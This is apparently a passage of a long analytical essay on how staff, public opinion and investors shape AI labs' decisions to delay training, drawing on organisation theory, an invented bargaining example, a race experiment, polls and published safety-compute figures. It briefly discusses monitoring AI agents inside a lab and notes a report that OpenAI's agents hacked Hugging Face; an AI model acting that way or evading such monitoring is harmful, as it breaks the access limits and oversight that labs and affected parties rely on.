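Leaders who need broad support also have a reason to be vague, because people can then back the same decision for different reasons. But the staff who carry it out need it to be precise. If a lab agreed to a delay "for safety" without agreeing on what work must be finished before training starts, people would have the same argument again when the new date arrived.

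Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, objected that it is often hard to tell what the three models assume, and that the organisational and bureaucratic models overlap. They proposed sorting models by the number of decision-makers, whether those people share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Under this scheme, having many decision-makers does not imply that their goals conflict. Teams that all want a safe model can still fail to delay a run if the people who find a problem don't know who schedules the chips. A lab that announces a delay and then shortens it may have two factions, or one chief executive who began with poor information and then learned more. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book did not resolve some of these conceptual problems.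 The three models are more useful for suggesting explanations of a lab's delay than for deciding among them.

### Promises as payment

The organisation theorist James March explained what leaders can offer when bargaining inside a company in his 1962 paper "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" and a 1963 book with Richard Cyert. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, credits these works with founding the political view of organisations. March described the executive as a "political broker" who cannot settle conflicts just by paying people or by getting them to agree on one overriding goal. Cyert and March argued that only individuals, not groups, have goals, and that executives hold a coalition together with side payments, many of which are commitments about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty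 by promising to favour strategy over finance.

In a lab, the side payment might be a share of compute for the safety team or a rule that certain safeguards must be in place before training begins. A safety team might accept a launch it dislikes in return for a delay before the next run, and the capability researchers might accept that delay in return for more chips afterwards. In this account, a delay may be a concession made to win agreement to an earlier decision, rather than a response to anyone's estimate of the danger.

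Staff can seldom enforce leaders' promises about compute or safeguards, because few of them appear in a contract. The promises therefore help win agreement only from staff who trust the leaders to keep them. Once leaders have broken one, they have to make a larger concession, such as an immediate delay, to get the same agreement.

March also argued that when people disagree, staff slant what they report to influence the decision, and leaders learn to discount it. If a safety team warns of danger before every run, leaders may treat the warning as routine even when the danger is new. They may then pay more attention to a warning when the person giving it risks something, for example by offering to resign. Staff can also influence a decision without saying anything. Gibbons quotes the management writer Chester Barnard, who wrote in 1938 that good executives do not issue orders that people will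 not obey. A leader who expects the research division to resist a delay might never propose one, so there would be no dispute to report.

### Leaving, complaining and staying loyal

Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gave the usual names to the ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit means leaving it, and voice means trying to change it from within. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to use voice.

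Exit and voice can weaken each other. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about quality had switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The researchers who care most about a lab's safety may likewise be the first to resign. Their resignations can still inform outsiders, but they leave fewer people inside the lab to argue for delaying a training run.

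The threat of exit can also strengthen voice, because leaders have more reason to listen to people who might leave. A group can make the threat together, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 after its board dismissed Altman. Loyalty keeps people at a lab, where they can raise concerns, but it also makes them less likely to carry out a threat to leave.

Staff who stay and object can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the US government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount. The same could happen to a safety team whose leaders expect it to ask for a delay every time. Its presence might even reassure colleagues that somebody had considered the risks.

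### Workers who care about the mission

Staff who stay can also respond by working less hard. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* studies organisations whose workers value a project's success for its own sake, such as doctors who want to save lives. The probability that a project succeeds equals the worker's effort, e, and effort reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, who then pays the worker a bonus, b. A worker who believes in the mission also gets a personal benefit, θ, from success. The employer cannot observe effort directly.

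The worker does best by setting e = b + θ, so belief in the mission can replace money. When outside job offers are poor and the employer values success more than the worker does, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2. Suppose π is 0.6. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30 percent of the time, while a worker with a θ of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. After paying the bonus, the employer gains 0.09 on average from the first worker and 0.16 from the second. If the motivated worker stops believing in the mission but does not quit, the employer loses 0.07 on average, and a count of resignations would not show this loss.

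Besley and Ghatak also let the employer choose the mission, as a point between 0 and 1. In a lab, 0 could mean training at once and 1 the longest delay that anybody wants. If the leader's ideal is 0 and the researchers' ideal is 1, and each side values success less the further the chosen point is from its ideal, the leader does best by choosing 0.5. The leader accepts some delay because the researchers then work harder, even if none of them threatens to leave.

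That result requires an enforceable agreement on the mission. Without one, the leader will choose 0 as soon as the researchers have joined, and researchers who foresee this will be less motivated from the start. Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees could protect an organisation against this "mission drift". March's leaders, who reward people with promises, face the same difficulty.

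When workers have good offers elsewhere, their job must be worth as much to them in total as those offers, so an employer can pay smaller bonuses to workers who value its mission. AI researchers are probably close to this case. A lab that lost their trust would have to pay more to keep them, even if none of them worked any less.

In this model, workers also tend to join employers who share their mission, which raises productivity but makes the organisation harder to change. If AI labs sort their staff in this way, a lab known for caution will attract people who welcome a delay, and a lab known for speed will attract people who resent one. Staff pressure would then widen the difference between the labs. It would also constrain a cautious leader at the fast lab as much as a reckless leader at the cautious one.

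The model has one employer and one worker per project, so it leaves out colleagues who persuade each other and rivals who gain from a delay. Its bonus also depends on the mission's success, whereas many lab employees hold shares, whose value may rise with sales whether or not the models are safe.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how departures and public reaction combine. The leader loses 1 point for each week of delay, because the lab's lead shrinks, and 0.3 points for each researcher who leaves, equivalent to about two days of delay. Thirty researchers will leave if the delay is under 4 weeks, because they think the lab is being reckless. Twenty others will leave if it exceeds 8 weeks, because their own work has stalled. In some versions, the public also imposes a penalty of 5 points unless it sees a delay of at least 6 weeks. The table gives the leader's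 total loss.

| Weeks of delay | Lead only | Lead and departures | Public penalty, delay visible | Public penalty, delay invisible | Staff who want speed, delay visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| 9 | 9 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 27 |
| Leader's choice | 0 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 0 weeks |

A leader who considers only the lead doesn't wait at all. One who also considers departures waits 4 weeks, because the loss is then 4, compared with 9 for training at once. When the public penalty is included, waiting 6 weeks gives the smallest loss. If outsiders cannot observe the delay, they impose the penalty whatever the leader does, so the two extra weeks don't reduce it and the leader waits only 4.

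In the last column, 60 researchers leave if the delay exceeds 3 weeks, and none leave because it is too short. The leader loses only the public penalty of 5 by training at once, but loses 24 by waiting 6 weeks. The public would therefore need to impose a penalty of more than 24 to get a 6-week delay from this lab. A penalty above 2 is enough at the lab with cautious staff, because the leader there is already willing to wait 4 weeks.

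The public and the staff therefore reinforce each other at the cautious lab. If nobody there would leave, the public penalty alone would not produce any delay, since a penalty of 5 is smaller than the loss from waiting 6 weeks. Pressure from staff alone produces a delay of 4 weeks, and the two together produce 6.

#### Whose departure matters

The twenty researchers who would leave after 8 weeks have no effect on any of these choices. The thirty cautious ones do, but fourteen of them would be enough. The leader would lose 4.2 if fourteen left, slightly more than from a 4-week delay, but only 3.9 if thirteen left. Sixteen of the thirty could therefore change their minds without affecting the decision, but if a seventeenth did, the delay would fall from 4 weeks to none. A single researcher could have the same influence if the leader would lose more than 4 from that person's departure. The number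 of people who sign a letter is therefore a poor measure of influence unless it is also clear how much the leader would lose if they left and whether they would really go.

Doubt about the threat matters in the same way. A leader who puts the chance that the thirty will leave below 44 percent does better by training at once.

The thirty cautious researchers will accept no less than 4 weeks, but the leader would rather wait 8 weeks than lose all of them. A longer delay would drive out the other twenty. By bargaining together, the thirty could therefore get up to 4 more weeks than the threat of exit alone would win them, provided the leader believed they would leave over anything shorter than they demanded.

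#### What shares change

Shares can weaken the threat to leave. If seventeen of the thirty stay because resigning would lose them valuable shares, only thirteen leave and the leader does not wait, even if the seventeen are as worried about the danger as before. Shares can also make staff want a shorter delay, since a delay that costs the lab sales may lower the share price. But staff who have already sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign. Share ownership could therefore strengthen or weaken a trust constraint, depending on when staff can sell and what they lose by leaving.

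#### What outsiders can verify

The public penalty can work without perfect verification. Suppose outsiders recognise a 6-week delay with probability q and otherwise impose the penalty of 5 by mistake. The leader then loses 6 + 5(1 − q) by waiting 6 weeks and 9 by waiting 4, and so prefers the longer delay if q is above 0.4. An embedded evaluator who raised q from 0.2 to 0.6 would add two weeks to the delay, even if the public were no angrier and the leader no more cautious. At the lab whose staff want speed, the same evaluator would make no difference.

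### What a small safety team can obtain

The thirty cautious researchers have influence because there are many of them and the leader is not in a great hurry, but neither condition may hold. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers a lab in a rush, whose leaders pay little attention to the danger of misaligned models and where only about ten employees take it seriously. Shlegeris argues that these ten must be easier to tolerate than to fire. They can obtain only measures that use little compute and barely interfere with anyone else's work, because colleagues will get any other measure reversed.

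The invented example gives similar results. Ten departures reduce the leader's payoff by 3, so the ten can obtain any concession that reduces it by less than 3. They can't obtain a 4-week delay, which reduces it by 4. Larger groups also have less bargaining power when the leader is in a hurry. If each week of delay reduces the payoff by more than 2.25 instead of 1, the leader would rather lose all thirty cautious researchers than wait 4 weeks. A delay to a large training run is about the most expensive thing a safety team can ask for, so a small team at a hurried lab is unlikely to get one through its own bargaining power.

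Shlegeris still thinks that ten such people could reduce the risk substantially by collecting evidence of danger, installing safeguards and doing alignment research. He therefore recommends developing safety techniques now that need few resources, including some that outsiders can hand to a team inside. His argument also gives safety researchers a reason to stay at a careless lab, because the first ten there add much more than another ten at a lab that already has hundreds.

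This is probably too optimistic, because hardly any useful safeguard leaves other teams unaffected. To monitor what AI agents do inside the lab, for example, the safety team needs access to other people's logs and help from the engineers who maintain those systems. The safety team can partly address this by checking the logs afterwards instead of blocking actions as they happen, and by giving other teams analyses they find useful. But checking afterwards can be too late to stop an AI system that does its damage quickly.

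Compute is another weak point. Shlegeris imagines the ten having 3 percent of the company's compute. If the company has a thousand researchers, dividing compute by headcount would give the ten 1 percent, and leaders who doubt the value of the work might give them less.

The ten may also not know what is happening. Information spreads poorly in any company of a thousand people, and leaders who worry about leaks could move their most advanced work to a small trusted group. If the ten cause too much trouble, leaders may stop hiring people like them. Ten researchers chosen at random might achieve very little, because the job takes both political and technical skill.

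Other objections suggest that a small team could win expensive measures. It may have allies outside the lab. If the ten resigned publicly and this brought the public penalty of 5, the leader would lose 8 instead of 3, so the team could bargain for almost eight weeks of delay. It could also find evidence that changes how dangerous the leaders think the next model is, though leaders who dislike the findings can stop the team from publishing. Some safeguards, such as a filter that stops customers from misusing a chatbot, help sell the product, so leaders will pay for them without pressure.

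The claim that small teams get only measures that require few resources is therefore convincing, but only if leaders will not change their minds and the team has no outside support. The objections about access and information are more serious than the dispute over the share of compute, because a larger budget would not help a team that never learned about the dangerous project.

### How to tell whether staff constrain a leader

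A staff constraint binds if leaders would have chosen a different delay had they not expected staff to react. Resignations alone cannot show whether it binds. In the invented example, the leader who gives way to the thirty researchers waits 4 weeks and loses nobody. Staff leave when leaders accept the loss or misjudge how staff will react. A lab with no protest resignations might have indifferent staff or leaders who always anticipate what staff want.

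Good evidence that staff influenced a decision would be a dated plan that changed after leaders learned what staff would accept, while the known risks, rivals' progress and public attention stayed the same. If leaders privately planned no delay, then delayed for exactly as long as a staff ultimatum demanded, the change would be hard to explain in any other way. The length of a delay can also be evidence, because if the security work takes two weeks and the lab waits four, something other than that work accounts for the difference.

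Another test is whether delays change with the harm that departures do to the lab. If the leader in the example could replace researchers more easily, so that the loss from each departure fell below about 0.13, the 4-week delay would disappear even though the staff's views were the same. AI might cause such a change. Anthropic says that Claude already drives over a quarter of its research and development, and a lab that needs fewer researchers may worry less about losing them. But it might also depend more heavily on the few who direct the AI systems. Delays that shrink or grow with the harm from departures would point to a staff constraint, because a leader acting on conviction would have no reason to adjust the delay in this way.

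Most of these tests need inside accounts, which are difficult to use. Allison warned that official documents tend to hide bargaining, that each participant knows only a small part of the story, and that memories soon become coloured. He recommended interviewing many participants soon after the event. At an AI lab, that would mean hearing from the head of research and the finance chief as well as the safety team, and from people who stayed as well as people who left. Interviewers would also need to ask leaders which longer delays they had considered but never proposed.

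## Experiments and surveys on staff, job seekers and the public

Models of competing labs assume that people in a race respond to what their rivals do, and models of leaders and staff assume that some workers value an employer's mission as well as its pay. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but almost never on people who run or work at AI labs. Evidence about the public comes mostly from polls, which measure people's opinions much better than how they would act on them.

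### A race game for paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up online volunteers and had them play companies racing each other for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe moves. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

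Unsafe moves put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had played unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers kept their points from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

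Under these rules, a player gains from a little corner-cutting even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. The table shows a player's average points in a nine-round race, which is the average length under the rules.

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
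| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, a player whose rival always plays safe does worse by always playing unsafe than by playing safe. But one unsafe move is enough to win, and even in the 90 percent group it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Both players have the same incentive to make that move, and a player who stays safe while the other does not ends up with almost nothing.

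Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, in 2024 and 2025. Many ran out of time or failed a test on the rules, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 percent were South African.

The two researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but 56 percent of moves were unsafe in both groups. A player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. They then added the 10 percent group, in which 64 percent of moves were unsafe. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that allow for the pairing and the players'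 backgrounds. The new group also played months later and was 69 percent South African, against 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so the difference may not be due to the risk at all.

#### What rivals did to each other

The better-known results come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after these predictions failed. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had played unsafe as when the rival had also played safe. This ratio comes from a coefficient of 0.607 (standard error 0.192), so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.7.

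The evidence that falling behind leads players to make unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third (the coefficient is −0.296 per step ahead, with a standard error of 0.149). The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Without the player's first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113. Among players who had just played unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again.

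The effects of the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and race position (p = 0.064) both miss the 5 percent threshold in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned before the experiment. That regression allows each pair its own baseline tendency to take risks. The coefficient for the rival's move also falls by more than half, to 0.282. Some pairs may have played more unsafe moves throughout, which can look like copying in an analysis that pools all the pairs.

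The experiment gives moderate support to the idea that people copy a rival's unsafe behaviour and weak support to the idea that trailing makes them reckless. It can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because every player had a rival.

#### How far volunteers can stand in for lab leaders

Like lab leaders, the volunteers had to decide without knowing when the race would end or what the rival would do next. But they differed from lab leaders in nearly everything that concerns trust. They were anonymous, stood to win a few pounds, and had no colleagues who might resign or customers who might leave. They could not talk to the rival or make public promises. They also saw every move the rival made, whereas labs see little of each other's safety investment, so copying of this kind should be harder between labs.

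In the game, a setback hurts only the winner, whereas many AI researchers worry about a catastrophe that would also hurt labs that finished second. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays unsafe, a player who does the same will tie and average 7 points. A player who plays safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards will lose the race but average about 17. Players who knew that a rival's disaster would ruin them too might have been more careful, or might have raced harder to keep a careless rival from winning.

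The size of these effects is almost no guide to what Amodei or Altman would do. The game is better evidence against a general assumption in the race models, that competitors calculate the danger precisely and adjust to it. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference to how the volunteers played, though in a simplified version of the game that Fernández Domingos and Han solved, the same change should make players who open with a safe move do best.

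### Job seekers and an employer's purpose

Field experiments on recruitment involve real jobs and pay, so they come closer to the choices that give staff influence over a lab. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a firm, hired people for data entry, and varied what the job advertisements offered. Advertising the work as socially oriented raised the number of applicants by 25 percent, about as much as raising the wage by 36 percent. It also attracted people who were more productive and did better work.

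Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran experiments on two online marketplaces for short jobs. Workers who read about the employer's social responsibility before stating their price asked for less money than others did for the same job. This matches Besley and Ghatak's model, in which an employer can pay less to workers who share its mission.

A social purpose can also make staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 20 percent more of them shirked their main task when the employer added a charitable element to the job. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves a lapse elsewhere. If the same thing happened at a lab with a reputation for safety, its staff might check their own work less carefully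 because they felt they were already doing good.

#### Whether this carries over to AI researchers

Leading AI researchers have reasons to care more about an employer's mission than data-entry workers do. Several labs may offer them more money than they can easily spend, so they could choose between similar offers based on the mission. They also know far more about what each lab does, and many believe the work could be dangerous.

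Other differences weaken the comparison. A charitable message doesn't interfere with a data-entry worker's job, but a lab's safety investment can hold up a researcher's own project, which would put some recruits off. A lab also gains little from 25 percent more applicants if it needs twenty particular people, most of whom already have an opinion of it. And giving up 36 percent of a data-entry wage means losing a few dollars an hour, but on a million-dollar salary it means losing $360,000 a year, and these experiments don't show that a researcher would accept that.

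A lab could easily test whether its safety commitments attract recruits. It could send otherwise identical recruiting messages to several hundred researchers, describe its safety commitments in half of them, and count the replies and accepted offers. No lab appears to have published such an experiment. Without one, the main evidence that safety commitments attract recruits is reports, like those Amodei offers, from people who have already chosen Anthropic.

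### Surveys of AI researchers

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers what they would do if their employer did something they objected to. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 68 percent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar 2016 survey. The definition of safety changed between the two surveys, which could account for some of the rise.

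Thirty-one percent of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out to the media or online. The decision was hypothetical, most respondents already opposed such work, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. A six-week difference in a training schedule would be a much less clear reason to resign.

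Respondents also rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Among private companies, they had relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. They trusted Facebook, now Meta, least of the American companies. Anthropic did not yet exist. Respondents were more likely to work in universities than people who did not respond, so their answers are a poor guide to the views of lab employees, even for 2019.

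No published survey seems to have sampled the employees of Anthropic, OpenAI or any other leading lab from a known list and asked whether they trust their leaders. *Pacing the Frontier* is a petition, so it gives no information about the views of lab employees who did not sign it. A useful survey would need a list of all staff, a random sample from it, a guarantee of anonymity and a count of the people on each team who did not respond. Without that count, readers could not tell whether capability researchers were content or had not replied.

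### Polls on the pace of AI

Polls consistently find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, published the latest in October 2026. It found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This majority seems to depend little on the answer options. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also let people say that they were not sure, and 16 percent did. Only 19 percent chose "about right", but 63 percent still said "too quickly".

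Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI. In a poll from late May and early June, 66 percent of them thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026), but only about half said "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll in the autumn. Between the two polls, President Trump argued against a slowdown, though the polls also used different methods, which could explain some of the gap.

Answers to questions about catastrophe depend far more on wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 adults, taken from 24 to 27 September, in which 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned when asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In October, a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post asked how high the risk of human extinction from AI was, and only 33 percent called it high, according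 to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two results are compatible, because people can worry about a danger they consider unlikely, but quoting only the 73 percent would make the public sound much more alarmed than quoting only the 33 percent.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls to see how much the wording affected the general attitudes to AI that people reported. Each poll used a random sample of 1,320 to 3,488 adults. Roser left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew put the same question to a random sample.

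More people were negative than positive in every poll Roser included. In Pew's June poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. But 37 percent chose a middle answer, and polls without one produce much higher positive figures. In the ABC and Post poll, for example, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good.

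#### Slowing down without losing to China

Polls find more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it. In a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought that the United States must develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a different firm's online poll of 2,064 adults the same week, 48 percent favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 31 percent opposed it, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). A careful approach drew more support than a pause did. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten chose care over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

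A lab leader could use these figures to defend either a delay or a decision to continue. Most people want both slower development and an American lead, and pollsters rarely ask how much of one they would give up for the other.

### Trust in AI companies

Quinnipiac University also found in September that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in executives at AI companies. In a May survey of 3,270 adults by Bentley University and Gallup, only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, Semafor reported. Because these questions concern an industry rather than individual labs, they can't show whether the public trusts Anthropic more than OpenAI, or whether people would think better of a lab for a delay.

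Some pollsters have come closer to asking about slowdowns led by companies. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios and Harris poll in which 77 percent said businesses should get AI right even if that slowed progress. Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development were slower as a result. Both questions let people approve of caution in general without giving anything up themselves. The pollsters didn't ask whether people would pay more for a cautious lab's product or wait longer for it. All of these polls took place before Anthropic announced its six-week delay, so they can't show how the public reacted to it.

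The last of these surveys to name companies was much earlier, in June 2018. For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) questioned 2,000 adults through YouGov about several organisations, including Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. While 41 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI in the public interest, every named company scored lower than that category. OpenAI appeared only as an example of a non-profit research organisation, which it then was. If the pattern still holds, the public trusts most individual labs less than the industry as a whole.

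#### Why trust did not predict support for AI

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether people who trusted institutions were more supportive of developing AI, and found no relationship. They measured support on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The coefficient for trust in corporations to develop AI was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.03, so any effect in either direction was probably very small. Trust in governments and international bodies did not predict support either. This was surprising because studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted the institutions involved were more accepting of the technology.

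The wording of the question about support may explain some of the difference. Respondents first read examples of AI uses, such as blocking spam, translating languages and recommending films, which they could like regardless of what they thought of Google or the Pentagon. As Zhang and Dafoe point out, the questions about trust also covered only acting in the public interest, not competence or honesty. Their registered plan did not include this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest of their survey.

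Trust does seem to matter for people's views on restricting AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted the government were more likely to support these measures. Someone can therefore like AI without trusting its makers and still want the government to control them. The survey can't establish whether trust or views on regulation came first, since people who dislike regulation may be more likely to say they trust companies.

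If public trust in AI labs causes people to demand less regulation, it could reduce safety investment. A lab that convinced the public of its good intentions would weaken the demand for rules that might have forced it, and its less careful rivals, to slow down.

### Surveys of investors

Investors have more direct power over a lab than the public does, but there is little survey evidence about them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital (funding young companies in return for shares). In the survey, 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. But only 27 percent thought they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14 percent, or about eight people, rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

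Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that investors can't reward what they can't evaluate, and they recommend independent certification. Their argument is plausible, but a survey of 56 people is weak evidence for it, and venture investors may differ from the funds that will buy Anthropic's shares. If they are right, investors could penalise a visible delay more readily than a hidden lapse in safety, because they can measure lost sales but don't know how to measure danger.

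### When an attitude becomes a constraint

People's attitudes constrain a leader only if the leader expects people to act on them. Majorities have wanted slower AI for years without getting it. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 82 percent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Anthropic's Jack Clark discussed the results in a newsletter at the time, so at least one lab's leadership knew about them. The labs went on to release much more capable models.

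Customers have mostly acted against their stated opinions. Fox News found that the share of voters who used AI at least monthly rose by 6 points in the second half of 2025, to 48 percent. The share who were extremely or very worried about it had risen by 7 points in two years. The ABC and Post poll suggests why: 50 percent of people said AI was good for them personally, even though 57 percent called it bad for society. Someone who cancels a subscription loses the benefit and hardly affects the lab. Switching to another supplier is also a weak protest for the many people who distrust the whole industry.

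Voters give up little by acting, but their demands usually apply to every lab. A cautious lab in the lead could lose that lead by slowing down alone, but not under a rule that slowed every lab. It might therefore welcome the polls and use them to argue for regulation, rather than treat them as a reason to slow down before its rivals.

About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres, and opposition is higher still when the site is in their own community, The Pulse of NH reports. Residents can attend a planning meeting and stop a particular building. But they would object to the noise and the electricity bills however careful the lab was, so spending on safety would not reduce their opposition.

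Of the three groups, staff seem the most likely to act on their attitudes, though surveys of intentions can exaggerate how many would. Among machine-learning researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to. If the same share of the thirty cautious researchers in the invented example left, that would be about thirteen people, one too few to make the leader delay training.

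## Company records on compute, staffing and safety commitments

Outsiders learn what AI labs spend on safety mostly from figures and promises that the labs publish, since polls measure what people think of the labs and experiments measure how volunteers behave in a race. The published records are more concrete than opinions, but the labs usually decide what to count.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

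Anthropic seems to be the only leading lab that has published the share of its research compute that goes to safety. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The 6 percent estimate is a share of Anthropic's research compute, not of all its compute. According to accounts Gan cites, at least 73 percent of one leading lab's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took 73 percent of a lab's compute, 6 percent of research compute would be about 4.4 percent of the total. But the estimate probably leaves out some safety work, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because those run while the lab is serving customers.

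The figure is also conservative, because Anthropic left out work that served safety and capability equally. If such work took another 10 percent of research compute, a lab that counted it could report 16 percent for the same week. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A team that spends a month planning how to test a model for deception, for example, may use very little compute.

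A single week is also a short sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute a week and other research uses 94. If a large training run adds 50 units to the other research one week, safety's share drops to 4 percent, even though safety work still uses 6 units.

The 6 percent predates both the public alarm and the staff protests, so it can serve as a baseline. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* gives 21 July as the date OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a later sample could show whether safety's share rose after staff and the public began to press for a slowdown. A rise would not prove that pressure caused it, because the same incidents gave leaders new reasons to worry about the danger.

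Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its numbers to change if labs coordinated on slowing down, as one would expect from the race models.

#### The 12 percent figure

Anthropic published a second number for the same week, and news reports disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes reports that about 12 percent of R&D compute went to AI-driven research, in which AI does most of the work. Soni reports that safety's share of research carried out by AI rose to 12 percent. Ghaffary and Scripps News make a broader claim, that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring.

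EconoTimes' version is more likely to be right, because Anthropic discussed two possible rules and each would need its own measurement. One rule would reserve compute for safety, and the other would limit how much compute AI research agents could use. On that reading, the 12 percent is the share of compute used by AI systems that help build their successors, rather than the share spent on safety. Anyone who relied on the "6 to 12 percent" range could believe that Anthropic spent up to twice as much on safety as it claimed.

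#### Other labs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable share. In the week of Anthropic's report, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour. This information is useful, but it does not show how much OpenAI spends on safety.

Anthropic's 6 percent is hard to judge without rivals' figures. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use, more than five times Anthropic's share. But a budget includes salaries as well as chips, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

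### How many people work on safety

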